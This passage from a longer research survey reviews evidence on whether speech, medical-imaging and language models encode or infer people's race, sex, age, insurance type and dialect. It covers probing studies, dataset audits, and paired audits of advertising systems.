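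Herron, Rossato and colleagues (2026), in *Speaker Group Encoding in Self-supervised Speech Recognition Models*, found no significant benefit from nonlinear probes. At first, their probes learned which individual speakers belonged to which group, and did much worse on new voices. This problem can inflate any result of this kind, and the researchers corrected it by training the probes to ignore who was speaking.

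In one study's main experiment, researchers fine-tuned some copies of the same pretrained speech networks to identify speakers and others to transcribe speech. In the copies that identified speakers, gender and age stayed readable through the later layers, often more so than before fine-tuning. Both became considerably harder to read in the later layers of the copies that transcribed speech.

Training a speech transcriber removed much of the information that depends on pitch from its final layers, which is some of the best support for the argument that a model learns only what its label requires. The transcriber does not need pitch in those layers because a high voice and a low voice can say the same words. However, training did not remove all of this information, and it could still be recovered from the middle layers, so the protection depends on which layer an attacker can see.

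Probes could detect dialect and whether someone was a native speaker about as well after the networks were trained for transcription as before. The same was true of ethnicity, although the probes could barely detect it in some of the networks even before this training. Herron and colleagues suggest that these attributes survive because they affect how people pronounce words and where they pause. Information about accent can help a network recognise the same word when a Southerner and a New Englander pronounce it differently.

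## Race, sex and other patient attributes in medical images

*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022), the best-known study on whether medical imaging models encode race, mostly examines networks trained to predict it. These networks learned from scans labelled with each patient's race and predicted race very accurately. This shows that race is recoverable from a scan, but not that a network trained to find disease encodes it. The two claims are easy to confuse. For example, a 2024 MIT news release, *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, summarises the work as showing that "diagnostic models can accurately predict race".

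### Networks trained to predict race

Gichoya and colleagues used nine collections of scans. The three largest, from hospitals in Boston, Stanford and Atlanta, hold about 680,000 chest X-rays from 209,000 patients. Networks trained to tell Asian, Black and White patients apart had AUCs between 0.97 and 0.99 on new patients from the same collection, and between 0.91 and 0.98 on patients from the other hospitals. Networks trained to distinguish Black from White patients on other scans had AUCs of about 0.9 for X-rays of the neck and hand, 0.81 for mammograms and 0.96 for chest CT scans. The chest CT AUC fell to 0.87 and 0.90 in collections from elsewhere.

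The researchers then looked for a simple explanation. If the networks were inferring race from body size, for example, body size alone should predict race well.

| Information used to predict race | AUC | AUC of a network given the images |
|---|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| Recorded diagnoses | 0.61 | 0.97 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and body build together | 0.65 | above 0.95 |

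The networks also predicted race well among patients of similar body-mass index and those whose X-rays showed no disease. Removing the brightest parts of the image, which include bone, made little difference, although Gichoya and colleagues could not check whether some bone remained. The networks usually predicted race almost as well from a ninth of the image as from the whole, so they did not depend on any one part.

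Image quality did not fully explain the predictions either. Networks trained on scans from a single hospital or a single type of equipment still predicted race. Blurring the images lowered the AUC to 0.64–0.72, and adding noise lowered it to 0.74–0.80. Networks did better than chance even on images shrunk to 4 by 4 pixels.

These tests show that no single factor accounts for the result. The paper's abstract rules out proxies altogether, but its discussion says that a combination of features could be partly responsible. Many cues that each predict race poorly could predict it well together, as in the example of the 25 websites. The measurements were also crude. Two people with the same body-mass index can look quite different on an X-ray, which shows how their weight is distributed.

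*Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2020) had earlier reported a much lower AUC, 0.66, for a network trained to recognise Black patients among 1,296 people with acute respiratory failure at one hospital. Gichoya and colleagues suggest that pretraining the network on other X-ray collections may have lowered its AUC. This seems unlikely, because networks with the same pretraining reached AUCs of 0.96 for sex and 0.91 for obesity.

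The small number of Black patients is a better explanation. They made up 9% of the group, which left roughly 75 for training and about 23 for testing. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.54 to 0.79. Even the upper end is well below 0.98, so chance in the test cannot explain the whole difference, but the network may have had too few examples to learn the task well.

### Networks trained only to find disease

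The main evidence on diagnostic models comes from *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023). It is the journal version of the study whose probes predicted race from an untrained network. Glocker, Jones and colleagues used a disease network that detected 14 conditions. They split the Stanford X-rays into training and test patients exactly as Gichoya and colleagues had, so the two studies' AUCs for race can be compared.

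| What the network was trained on | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race (Gichoya and colleagues) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Disease, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Nothing (random weights) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The disease network encoded race, but race was much harder to read from it than from a network trained on race. The networks' different designs do not explain this gap, because when Glocker and colleagues trained their own design on disease, sex and race together, its average AUC for race was about 0.17 higher than the probe's.

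The network trained only on White patients encoded race as well as the one trained on all patients, which matches the result for Song and Shmatikov's gender classifiers trained on a single race. Neither disease-trained network encoded race noticeably better than the network trained on everyday photographs, so a probe could have found race even if training on disease had added no information about it.

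Sex was easier to predict. The probe's AUC was above 0.90 on the disease network, a network trained only on men, and the network trained on photographs. Training a network directly on sex raised the average AUC by only about 0.07.

These figures may understate how much information the disease network encodes, because the probe was linear. A linear probe missed most of the information about gender in the ArcFace face recognition network.

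According to Glocker and colleagues, the 2022 study also included a probe on a frozen disease network, and the probe could predict race even though race and disease were poorly correlated. Gichoya and colleagues concluded that diagnostic models risk relying on race, but a probe's result alone cannot show whether a model uses race in its diagnoses.

Race was also hard to see in the disease network's representation without a probe. Glocker and colleagues plotted the representation's 1,024 numbers along the four directions in which patients differed most. Younger patients visibly clustered, but patients of the same race or sex did not. Statistical tests still found differences between racial groups along some of these directions. A probe can combine small differences across all 1,024 numbers, so a developer who relies on such plots could wrongly conclude that the network does not encode race.

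Glocker and colleagues also compared error rates between groups. They applied the same cut-off to everyone, set so that the network would wrongly report "no finding" for 20% of patients who had a finding. In the Boston collection, the error rate was 25% for Black patients and 19% for White patients. But the Black patients were younger on average, and a larger share of them had clear scans. The researchers therefore resampled the test set so that the racial groups were equal in size and similar in age and rates of disease, and the error rates became 21% and 20%.

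A gap remained for pleural effusion in the Stanford collection, where the network detected 72% of cases in Black patients and 78% in White patients after the same adjustment. Redrawing the test set does not change the network, so it encoded race to the same extent whether or not the gap closed. These comparisons cannot show whether the network uses this encoding in a way that contributes to the remaining gaps.

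### Foundation models

Developers increasingly start from a foundation model, which is trained on a large collection of data rather than built for one task. One such model, CheXzero, learned from chest X-rays paired with radiologists' written reports, without diagnostic labels. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained linear probes on its frozen representations. On 480 X-rays balanced by age, sex and race, the probes had AUCs of 0.92 for recognising women, 0.94 for patients aged 18 to 40, and 0.78 for Black patients.

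Nobody had trained CheXzero to predict these attributes, so this is evidence that the model encodes them. It is less clear for age and sex that the model learned them unprompted, because written reports can mention both. It is also unclear how much the medical training contributed, because there is no comparison with an untrained network or one trained on photographs.

*Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* extends the test to several models and about 230,000 X-rays. Linear probes predicted sex from the models' representations with an AUC of 0.94 and race with an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.77 for heart failure. However, the study also found that the models' disease predictions barely depended on race.

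Disease might explain such results if some illnesses are more common in one group. *SHORTKIT-ML* tests this by applying 13 methods for detecting demographic information in a representation to patients with the same diagnosis. In the Stanford collection, an average of 6.6 methods still detected sex and 6.3 detected race. These averages include three methods that are uninformative because they reported a detection in every case. Of the other ten, an average of 3.6 detected sex and 3.3 detected race. This is some evidence that disease is not the whole explanation, but most of the informative methods did not detect the attribute.

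*AI Chest X-ray Model Analysis Reveals Race and Sex Bias* (2023), a press release from the radiology society RSNA, reports that another foundation model's features related to disease detection differed significantly between men and women and between Asian and Black patients.

### What radiologists cannot see

Yang and colleagues also showed their 480 X-rays to three radiologists, each with more than ten years' experience of chest imaging. The radiologists judged sex fairly well and age much less well, and they did barely better than guessing on race.

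People who cannot see race on an X-ray may still train a model that detects it. Yang and colleagues deliberately gave the radiologists no practice at the task, whereas the probe learned from X-rays labelled with the patient's race. Radiologists do not get such practice in their ordinary work either, since nobody asks them to guess a patient's race and then corrects them. Their failure therefore does not show that people could not learn to do it.

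Networks can also use patterns that people cannot perceive. Gichoya and colleagues filtered broad shapes out of X-rays, leaving only fine detail. The radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the pictures were X-rays, but a network could still predict race from them. *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray* (Burns, Zaiman and colleagues, 2023) reduced each X-ray to a count of how many pixels had each level of brightness. Models could still predict race from these counts, which radiologists do not use to read X-rays.

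A person's inability to predict an attribute is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot recover it, and a hospital cannot rely on a radiologist to check whether it has removed race from a scan.

### Anatomy, scanner settings and hospitals

For some attributes, the source of the information is fairly clear. When Jabbour and colleagues mapped the parts of an X-ray that most affected their network's prediction of sex, the maps highlighted breast tissue and the shoulder blades. For age, they highlighted bones and joints, which suggested that the network used bone density. These explanations are plausible but unproven, because such maps show which regions affect a prediction without showing which features of those regions matter.

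The source is harder to identify for race because the information is spread across the image. Burns and colleagues' result does not rule out anatomy as the source. Counting pixels removes the outline of the body, but body size still affects how much of the image is light or dark, as do the scanner's settings.

Lotter's *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) gives evidence that the settings used to take an X-ray affect how models recognize race. Suppose a hospital X-rays emergency patients with a portable machine and patients with appointments in a dedicated room, and the two produce slightly different images. If Black patients more often arrive through the emergency department, the type of image is a clue to race, even though it has nothing to do with the patient's body. Lotter also found that reducing the influence of acquisition settings made the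 model less likely to miss disease in underserved groups.

Gichoya and colleagues had given less weight to this possibility. They noted that the Boston and Stanford hospitals each used the same imaging processes for all patients, "presumably independently of race", and that their networks also worked at other hospitals. The second point is evidence against a quirk of one building or machine, but not against a pattern that many American hospitals share, such as which patients tend to arrive as emergencies.

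*RadDiff* (2026) argues more strongly, perhaps too strongly, for a non-biological explanation. It trained a network on 15,000 chest X-rays to predict race, then selected scans of Asian and White patients that the network classified with over 95% confidence. A system that describes in words how two sets of images differ found large differences between the groups in how often the scans appeared normal. The paper concludes that non-biological factors largely drive race prediction, but the network may not have used this difference to predict race. A better test would be to change only that feature and check whether the prediction changes.

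### Insurance

*Algorithms Trained on Normal Chest X-rays Can Predict Health Insurance Types* (Chen, Abulibdeh and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) used only X-rays without signs of disease. The networks predicted a patient's type of insurance with an AUC of about 0.70 in the Boston collection and 0.68 in the Stanford one. Insurance type is not a physical trait, so any trace of it on an X-ray must be indirect. In the United States, it is closely related to income.

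The researchers trained these networks on insurance labels, so the result again concerns what can be recovered from the image and does not show that a disease model encodes insurance. AuntMinnie's *AI finds there's more on chest x-rays than meets the eye* reports a similar earlier result from a team at Mount Sinai in New York, whose networks were also trained to predict insurance and reached an AUC of 0.71.

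Age is an obvious explanation, because most Americans become eligible for Medicare, a public insurance programme, at 65. Jabbour and colleagues tested a similar prediction, whether patients had Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes. Their network had an AUC of 0.70, and so did age by itself, so the network may have been estimating age from the patient's bones. Insurance groups in such collections can differ greatly in age. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026), patients aged 60 or over contributed 81% of the X-rays for Medicare but only 28% for Medicaid. In the same study, most gaps in diagnostic performance between insurance groups were no longer significant once age was held fixed.

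Chen and colleagues tested whether patients' age, race and sex could explain how well their networks predicted insurance from chest X-rays. They predicted insurance from the recorded attributes without the X-rays, and concluded that these attributes were unlikely to account for the networks' performance. Networks trained on a single racial group could also predict insurance. When the researchers covered parts of the image in turn, they found that the information was spread across the upper and middle chest.

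The researchers suggest that the networks detect traces of equipment, clinical surroundings or how patients reach care. The researchers did not isolate any of these, and the networks may also be detecting differences in patients' health. Even an X-ray in which no radiologist reported a disease can reflect years of smoking, heavy work or poor nutrition.

### What a race label records

To predict a patient attribute, a network only needs the attribute to be statistically related to something in the image. Networks can predict insurance from X-rays, and insurance is not biological, so their ability to predict race does not make race a biological category. Gichoya and colleagues define race as a social, political and legal construct that depends on how people identify themselves and how others see them. They used self-reported race and note that genetic variation is greater within races than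 between them.

The race labels were also coarse. The researchers kept only Asian, Black and White patients, leaving out Native American patients because there were too few and Hispanic patients because hospitals recorded that group in different ways. Race was unknown for 28% of the Stanford patients. A network trained on these labels must assign everyone to one of the three groups, including a person with one Black and one White parent, and we can learn little about that person's ancestry from its answer.

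It is therefore more accurate to say that a network predicts a patient's recorded race than that it detects race. Differences in bodies, living conditions and medical care could all contribute to the prediction. The distinction helps explain the result, but it gives patients little protection. As Gichoya and colleagues point out, discrimination depends on the social category rather than on genes, so someone could use an accurate prediction of that category to discriminate.

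### Checking a dataset before training

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration have built a tool, G-AUDIT, that checks for these problems in the data rather than in a finished model. It received press coverage in August 2026, but *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) had already described the method. It builds on an approach from *Data AUDIT* (2023).

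The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* gives an example from Mathias Unberath, one of the tool's developers. Suppose a collection of skin photographs comes from a cancer clinic and a general clinic. The cancer clinic often puts a ruler in the picture to track a tumour's growth. A model trained on the collection may learn that rulers indicate cancer, and then fail on a photograph from a patient's phone.

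For the ruler to mislead a model, it must be related to the label and the model must be able to find it in the image. G-AUDIT measures both for every attribute A that the dataset records:

- Utility is the mutual information between A and the label Y, or how much knowing the attribute helps predict the diagnosis.
- Detectability is the mutual information between A and a prediction of A that another network makes from the image.

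The auditors divide the data into several parts, train the detectability network on all but one, and use it to predict the attribute for the images in the part left out. They repeat this with each part left out in turn, so that every image gets a prediction from a network that was not trained on it.

Measures of detectability need a further correction when disease affects the image. If cancer is more common in older patients, a network could recognise cancer and guess that the patient is old, without finding any other sign of age. The auditors therefore train separate networks on malignant and benign cases, so that neither can use differences in diagnosis to predict age. They do not separate cases by label when the label results from the input, because doing so could create a relationship that does not otherwise exist.

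Drenkow and colleagues applied the method to a dataset of 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, leaving out images with missing information. They also trained a network to distinguish malignant lesions from benign ones, froze its weights, and used a linear probe to predict each attribute. The last column gives the probe's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

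| Attribute | Utility | Detectability | F1 from the cancer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of the photograph | 0.052 | 0.862 | 0.981 |
| Original image height | 0.050 | 0.887 | 0.948 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 | 0.334 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 | 0.768 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 | 0.632 |

The year and the image height, which probably reflect the camera or clinic, pose the greatest risk by this measure. The original height was detectable even though the researchers had resized every image to the same dimensions. To estimate how much harm such a shortcut could do, they added an artificial mark to the images, trained a network on images where the mark was correlated with the diagnosis, and tested it on images where the correlation was reversed. For marks about as useful as the year or height, the AUC for cancer fell by about 0.2. This is a worst case, because real correlations seldom reverse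 completely and the mark was perfectly visible.

In the researchers' data, sex and skin colour were almost no help in predicting whether a lesion was malignant, which is close to what premise 4 requires. Yet the probe predicted sex from the cancer network with an F1 of 0.768, compared with about 0.5 for random guessing between two groups of similar size. The score for skin colour is harder to judge without knowing how common each shade was. The network had also been pretrained on everyday photographs, so its cancer training may not be why the probe could predict either attribute.

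For every attribute in the audit, this probe scored higher than the network the researchers had trained directly on that attribute. The cancer network was larger and more capable, which probably explains the difference. An attribute can therefore get a low detectability score even when it is present in the image, because the auditor's network was too weak to detect it.

G-AUDIT was designed to find attributes that might distort a diagnosis, so it ranks skin colour as a low risk. A patient concerned about privacy would care only about how easily a model can detect the attribute. The tool also needs a record of each attribute, so it could not flag insurance in a dataset that does not list it.

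Attributes can also overlap. In a second audit, of medical notes that might contain stigmatising language, clinical specialty had higher utility than race or sex for two of the three tasks. Drenkow and colleagues expect models to learn the specialty rather than race or sex. But in those records, all obstetrics and gynaecology patients were female, and about 95% of paediatrics patients were Black. A model that recognised the specialty would often reveal the patient's sex or race too.

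## What language models infer about the people who write

Clues like the clinical specialty in those medical notes appear in almost any writing, and training encourages a language model to learn them in a way that training a skin-cancer classifier does not. Developers first train a language model to predict each word of a text from the words before it. The label Y is therefore the author's next word, which depends partly on who the author is.

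Suppose a model is predicting the word after "and then my" in a post, and that word will be "husband" or "wife". Half the people who write one of these words at this point are women, and 95% of the women and 5% of the men write "husband". If the earlier text makes it 90% likely that the author is a woman, the best estimate of the probability of "husband" is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 5% = 86%, a weighted average like the one in the insurance example. A model that ignored the earlier text would predict 50%. Guessing the author's sex reduces the model's error even though nobody labelled the post with it, so premise 4 is false here.

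A network could reach the same 86% without a feature for sex, by learning a separate link from each earlier word to "husband". A shared feature would be more efficient, because a guess about the writer's sex also helps to predict many other words. A language model also has tens of thousands of possible next words, so it is closer to the conditions of Reizinger and colleagues' theorem than a classifier with two labels, although words are far from equally common. These are only reasons to expect that language models encode facts about writers. Researchers have tested whether they do by questioning models, probing their representations and comparing how the models treat different groups.

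### Asking the model outright

In the first large test, *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) took 520 Reddit profiles containing 5,814 comments and asked nine language models to infer up to eight attributes of each author. GPT-4 did best, with its first guess right 85.5% of the time and one of its first three right 95.2% of the time. It was most accurate for sex (98%) and least accurate for income (63%). In a made-up example, a comment complains about waiting at a junction for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 places the writer in Melbourne, where drivers use that manoeuvre.

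The researchers then used a commercial tool to strip names, places, dates and numbers from the comments. GPT-4 still identified the author's location about 55% of the time, down from 86%. The tool cut accuracy by 41 points for the attributes that a reader could spot most easily, but by only 8 points for the hardest ones, which depended on subtler clues.

These figures cover only attributes that human readers could also infer. Staab and colleagues took comments from forums likely to reveal personal attributes, read each profile themselves, and treated whatever they inferred with reasonable certainty as the correct answer. They kept 1,066 of the 4,160 possible facts (eight attributes for each of 520 people). GPT-4's 85.5% is therefore how often it agreed with careful readers on about a quarter of the facts, and its accuracy for a random Reddit user could be much lower.

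In *DAIQ*, Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025) tested what models infer when the text holds no clear evidence about its author. They gave 18 models 212 neutral questions, such as what to know before going on a cruise, and asked for the gender, race, income, location and education of the person asking. GPT-4.1 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok 4 guessed nearly every time, while GPT-5 almost always declined. Across the models, the usual guesses were male, White, high-income, urban and well educated.

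The prompt encouraged this by offering two options for each attribute and no "unknown". When Panda and colleagues added that option and told the models not to rely on stereotypes, guesses about gender and race almost disappeared. The first result may therefore mainly show that models guess when told to. It also reveals little about privacy. The questions had no known authors, so no guess could be right or wrong, and a model that answers "male" every time discloses nothing about anyone. Such a model could still do harm if it then treated everyone as a man.

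Models can also misread the evidence they have. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) tested six models on three handwritten answers to an exam question about happiness, by a 17-year-old man, a 28-year-old woman and a 45-year-old man. The 17-year-old's answer was the most formal and hedged, and the 45-year-old's was a light-hearted one about ice-hockey tickets. The models had to match each answer to its writer, and random guessing would be right a third of the time. In a separate test, they had to estimate the 17-year-old's age without seeing a list, and Lee counted an estimate as correct if it was within three years or gave a range that included 17.

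| Model | Answers matched correctly | Average stated confidence | Correct estimates of the 17-year-old's age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 17% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 0% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 25% | 86% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 0% |

The three weakest models usually assigned the 17-year-old's answer to the 28-year-old woman. Claude Fable 5's accuracy fell to 69% when Lee told the models that the answers came from a community-college biology final, even though writing for a teacher would help explain the formal tone. Reminding the models that writers adapt to their audience raised GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy to 84%.

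Three texts are too few to estimate an error rate for language models in general, and Lee does not claim one. They do show how a model can err by relying on a pattern that holds for most people. If older writers tend to be more formal, a model that treats formality as a sign of age will often be right, but it will misjudge a teenager who writes formally.

### Probing for a picture of the user

A model might infer more about a user than it reports, or form a guess only because someone asked. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, therefore trained linear probes on the internal representations of Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open chatbot from Meta. To get conversations with users whose attributes were known, they had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat play both the user and the assistant. For a male user, for example, the prompt stated that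 the user was male and added, "Make sure the conversation reflects this user's gender."

Chen and colleagues trained two kinds of probe to predict a user's gender, age, education and socioeconomic status from a chatbot's internal representations. One kind used the representation at the last word of an added, unfinished sentence, such as "I think the gender of this user is". The other used the representation at the end of the user's last message, with no added sentence. Both kinds predicted the attributes very well, and the researchers concluded that the chatbot builds an internal model of its user.

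In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) repeated the prediction without the chatbot. Garg gave a simple classifier only the counts of words, word pairs and short letter sequences in each conversation, weighted by how distinctive they were.

| Attribute | Guessing the largest group | Wording alone | Probe after the unfinished sentence | Probe after the user's message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age (four groups) | 25% | 98% | 98% | 96% |
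| Gender | 50% | 92% | 94% | 91% |
| Education (three groups) | 33% | 97% | 96% | 93% |
| Socioeconomic status (three groups) | 33% | 96% | 97% | 95% |

Garg calls the accuracy from wording alone the floor and the best accuracy that the full input allows the ceiling. A probe's score then becomes the share of the gap that it closes:

(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The better gender probe scores 94%, two percentage points above the 92% floor. This is a quarter of the gap between the floor and a ceiling of 100%, but it is well within the uncertainty of the floor. For education, both probes score below the floor.

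Counting words would have given almost the same scores as the probes, so the probes' high scores are not evidence that the chatbot has an internal picture of the user. The chatbot may still have one, since probes would also score highly on these conversations if it did. Garg makes both points and notes that settling the question would take conversations whose wording does not reveal the attribute. For disclosure, comparing the probes with guessing still matters more than comparing them with word counts, because someone might obtain the chatbot's representations without the conversations.

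Chen and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They found that their probes became more accurate in later layers, and took this as a sign that the probes were not simply reading the raw text. But each probe used the representation at a single position. In the first layers, that representation contains little information beyond the word at that position, while later layers add information from the rest of the conversation. So accuracy would rise with depth even if the chatbot merely collected telltale words.

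A better test would train on one source of conversations and test on another. When Garg trained the word-counting classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama-2-Chat's, its accuracy fell to 88% for age, 76% for gender and 90% for socioeconomic status, so it had partly learned how GPT-3.5 portrays these groups. The published probes have not been tested this way. If a gender probe stayed at 94% where the word-counting classifier fell to 76%, that would be much stronger evidence that the model has an internal representation of the user. Garg finds this kind of gap in classifying statements as true or false. When trained on comparisons of numbers and tested on Spanish–English translations, a classifier using only wording was right 49% of the time and the probes were right 97% of the time.

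Chen and colleagues also tried their probes on 19 real people, who chatted with Llama-2-Chat while a dashboard displayed the attributes the model appeared to assign them. After six turns, the readings for age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. This is weak confirmation, because all 19 participants had degrees and 11 were women. If the two who were over 35 were also under 65, a dashboard that always showed a college-educated adult woman would have been right 86% of the time.

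### Ordinary conversations

*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) uses the kind of data that Garg's objection requires. One of its datasets, PRISM, contains 8,011 conversations between language models and 1,500 people from 75 countries, who reported their own characteristics. The researchers asked Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight Chinese model, to infer seven of these characteristics from a single conversation. The scores are F1, which equals accuracy when the model gives one answer per conversation.

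| Attribute | Kimi K2.6 | Guessing the largest group |
|---|---|---|
| English proficiency | 70.4 | 58.9 |
| Gender | 58.6 | 49.8 |
| Ethnicity | 68.4 | 73.2 |
| Religion | 58.8 | 59.9 |
| Marital status | 58.3 | 59.3 |
| Age | 50.5 | 52.8 |
| Education | 33.0 | 59.7 |

Kimi beat the baseline only for English proficiency and gender. It guessed "male", "18–34" and "native speaker" too often, much like the models that had to guess who asked about cruises. Neplenbroek and colleagues turned off Kimi's reasoning mode to reduce computing costs, so these scores may understate what it can infer.

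The researchers also trained linear probes on two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B, and tested them on people who were not in the training data. Probes on the later layers generally beat the baselines by a small margin. On data balanced between two groups, where guessing would score about 50, the best probes scored about 70. English proficiency was again the easiest attribute to predict, perhaps because it affects almost every sentence a person writes. The study has no baseline that uses only the wording of the text, so even these modest scores may reflect word choice and topic.

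### How models treat different users

A model could treat two groups differently without being able to name either. To test for this, Neplenbroek and colleagues added a question to the end of each conversation, such as what salary to ask for or whether to see a doctor, and compared the answers given to different groups. Many of the differences were statistically significant but small. Where salary recommendations differed significantly, the largest gap between groups averaged $360 and never exceeded $571. Recommendations in individual conversations could differ by as much as $20,000.

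The topic of the earlier conversation affected salary recommendations more than the user's group did. Users who had discussed luxury travel got higher recommendations, and those who had discussed budgets or job hunting got lower ones. When two users had discussed different topics, Gemma's recommendations for them differed by an average of $1,678 if they belonged to the same group and $1,681 if they did not. When they had discussed the same topic, the averages were $1,494 and $1,508. A difference in topic therefore widened the average gap by more than $170, while a difference in group widened it by at most $14.

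Topics can still produce gaps between groups, because groups prefer different topics. Younger people in PRISM discussed job hunting more often, which helps explain why they received slightly lower salary recommendations. The model doesn't have to infer anyone's age for this to happen, just as an insurer can charge Black customers more through a proxy for genetic risk without estimating their race. But topic explains only part of the gap. Adding it to the researchers' statistical model reduced the already small influence of the demographic attributes by only about 14%.

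Dialect has a much clearer effect. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues gave language models short texts in African American English and in Standardized American English, and compared the adjectives the models associated with the speakers. In one set, the texts were paired by meaning, such as "I be so happy" and "I am so happy". No text mentioned race. They tested 12 models, ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

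GPT-4's five strongest associations with speakers of African American English were suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude and ignorant. When asked directly about African Americans, it gave passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic and brilliant as its top five. Across the models, the associations with the dialect most resembled the stereotypes Americans reported in a 1933 survey. In hypothetical decisions, the models also gave speakers of the dialect less prestigious jobs and were more likely to convict them and sentence them to death.

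Hofmann and colleagues found the effect for each of the eight dialect features they tested, such as leaving out "is" or writing "finna" for "going to", and it was stronger in texts with more of these features. They also tested whether the models rate any dialect or any departure from standard English poorly, and found that this did not explain the results. It remains unclear whether the models first infer that a speaker is Black or whether they learned, from people's remarks about how others talk, to associate the dialect directly with the insults. The speaker suffers the same treatment either way, which a test that asks the model for the speaker's race could miss.

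Panda and colleagues looked for a similar effect with their neutral questions. When GPT-4.1 Mini guessed that a man was asking, its ordinary answer was slightly closer in meaning to the answer it gave a man than to the one it gave a woman, with average distances of 0.93 and 0.96. The topic could explain this without any hidden guess, since a question about investing might lead the model both to guess "male" and to answer in the style it uses for men.

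In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) stated the user's attribute directly, as in "For reference, I'm a woman," so the models did not have to infer it. For each of three small models, they subtracted the average representation of sentences by self-described novices from that of sentences by self-described experts. They used the difference to score how strongly the model represented each user as an expert. The scores shifted with the user's stated race and income, while the reading level of the answers changed consistently only with income. Contrary to familiar stereotypes, low-income, Hispanic and Black users scored higher in one model. The evidence on race and gender is uncertain, because a caption in the paper reports no significant differences for either. In a hiring task where only names signalled race and gender, they found differences in the internal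 scores but no significant differences in hiring rates.

### Why role-played users are easier to read

Probes identified the gender of role-played users 94% of the time, while Kimi identified the gender of real users 59% of the time. The models and methods differ, and so do the conversations. A generator that must make the user's gender show will add clues that most people would have no reason to include. Chen and colleagues checked their data by asking GPT-4 to infer each user's assigned gender, and it was right for 93% of the conversations. They treated this as a sign of quality, but it also shows that the gender was usually obvious.

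Role-played users also resemble one another more than real people do. A chatbot told to play a 17-year-old would be unlikely to write the formal answer that Lee's student wrote. The same two generators produced the training and test conversations, so a probe could succeed by learning patterns specific to their output. One of them was Llama-2-Chat itself, so some of the probes' success may come from the chatbot's own stereotypes of its users.

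Real users give a model the strongest evidence of their group when they state it outright. Neplenbroek and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which Tonneau and others asked Llama 3.1 8B to infer users' race from names, dialect and past conversations. The model mostly answered "White" unless the user had stated their race. Names and dialect can therefore change how a model treats someone even when it would not name the person's group correctly.

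The amount of text probably matters too. Staab and colleagues gave GPT-4 an average of 11 comments per person, chosen from revealing forums, whereas Kimi received one conversation, often on a subject the researchers had suggested. Weak clues add up, as they did with the 25 websites, so months of one person's chats could reveal far more than a single conversation, though none of these studies tested that.

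## Audits of advertising, lending and hiring systems

Probing a model requires access to its representations, which companies that place advertisements, approve loans or rank job applicants rarely give to outsiders. Researchers can still audit a closed system by choosing its inputs and recording its outputs.

In a paired audit, auditors submit two inputs that differ in one detail and compare the decisions. Economists tested human employers this way in the early 2000s by sending out invented résumés under names such as Emily and Lakisha. If nothing else differs, a consistent gap in outcomes must come from the name. An advertising platform chooses who sees an ad rather than judging applications, so auditors give it a list of people whose sex or race they know and measure whom it picks next. Auditors who can obtain past decisions and their outcomes can also check whether the decisions were equally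 accurate for each group.

These methods can show that outcomes are skewed, but not that a model encodes the attribute. If a résumé that lists Mandarin scores higher than an otherwise identical one that lists Tamil, the model may have inferred that the first applicant is Chinese and raised the score for that reason, or it may give Mandarin a higher score without representing ethnicity at all. The scores alone can't show which explanation is correct. Equal scores would not rule out encoding either, because a model can encode ethnicity without using it to score applicants.

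### Facebook's Special Ad Audiences

In 2018 the National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued Facebook for letting landlords and estate agents hide housing ads from protected groups. Under a settlement in March 2019, Facebook replaced its Lookalike Audiences tool with Special Ad Audiences for housing, credit and employment ads. Lookalike Audiences takes an advertiser's list of people (the source audience) and finds other users who resemble them. Special Ad Audiences also found similar users, but without using their age, gender, relationship status, religious views, political views, school, ZIP code or whom they were interested in.

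Because both tools were available at once, outsiders could test fairness through unawareness on a working commercial system. In *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) built source audiences from the public voter records of New York and North Carolina. They gave each source to both tools and asked for the 1% of American users who most resembled it. To measure the sex and age of the resulting audiences, they ran an ad for Google's search page and read Facebook's report of who saw it.

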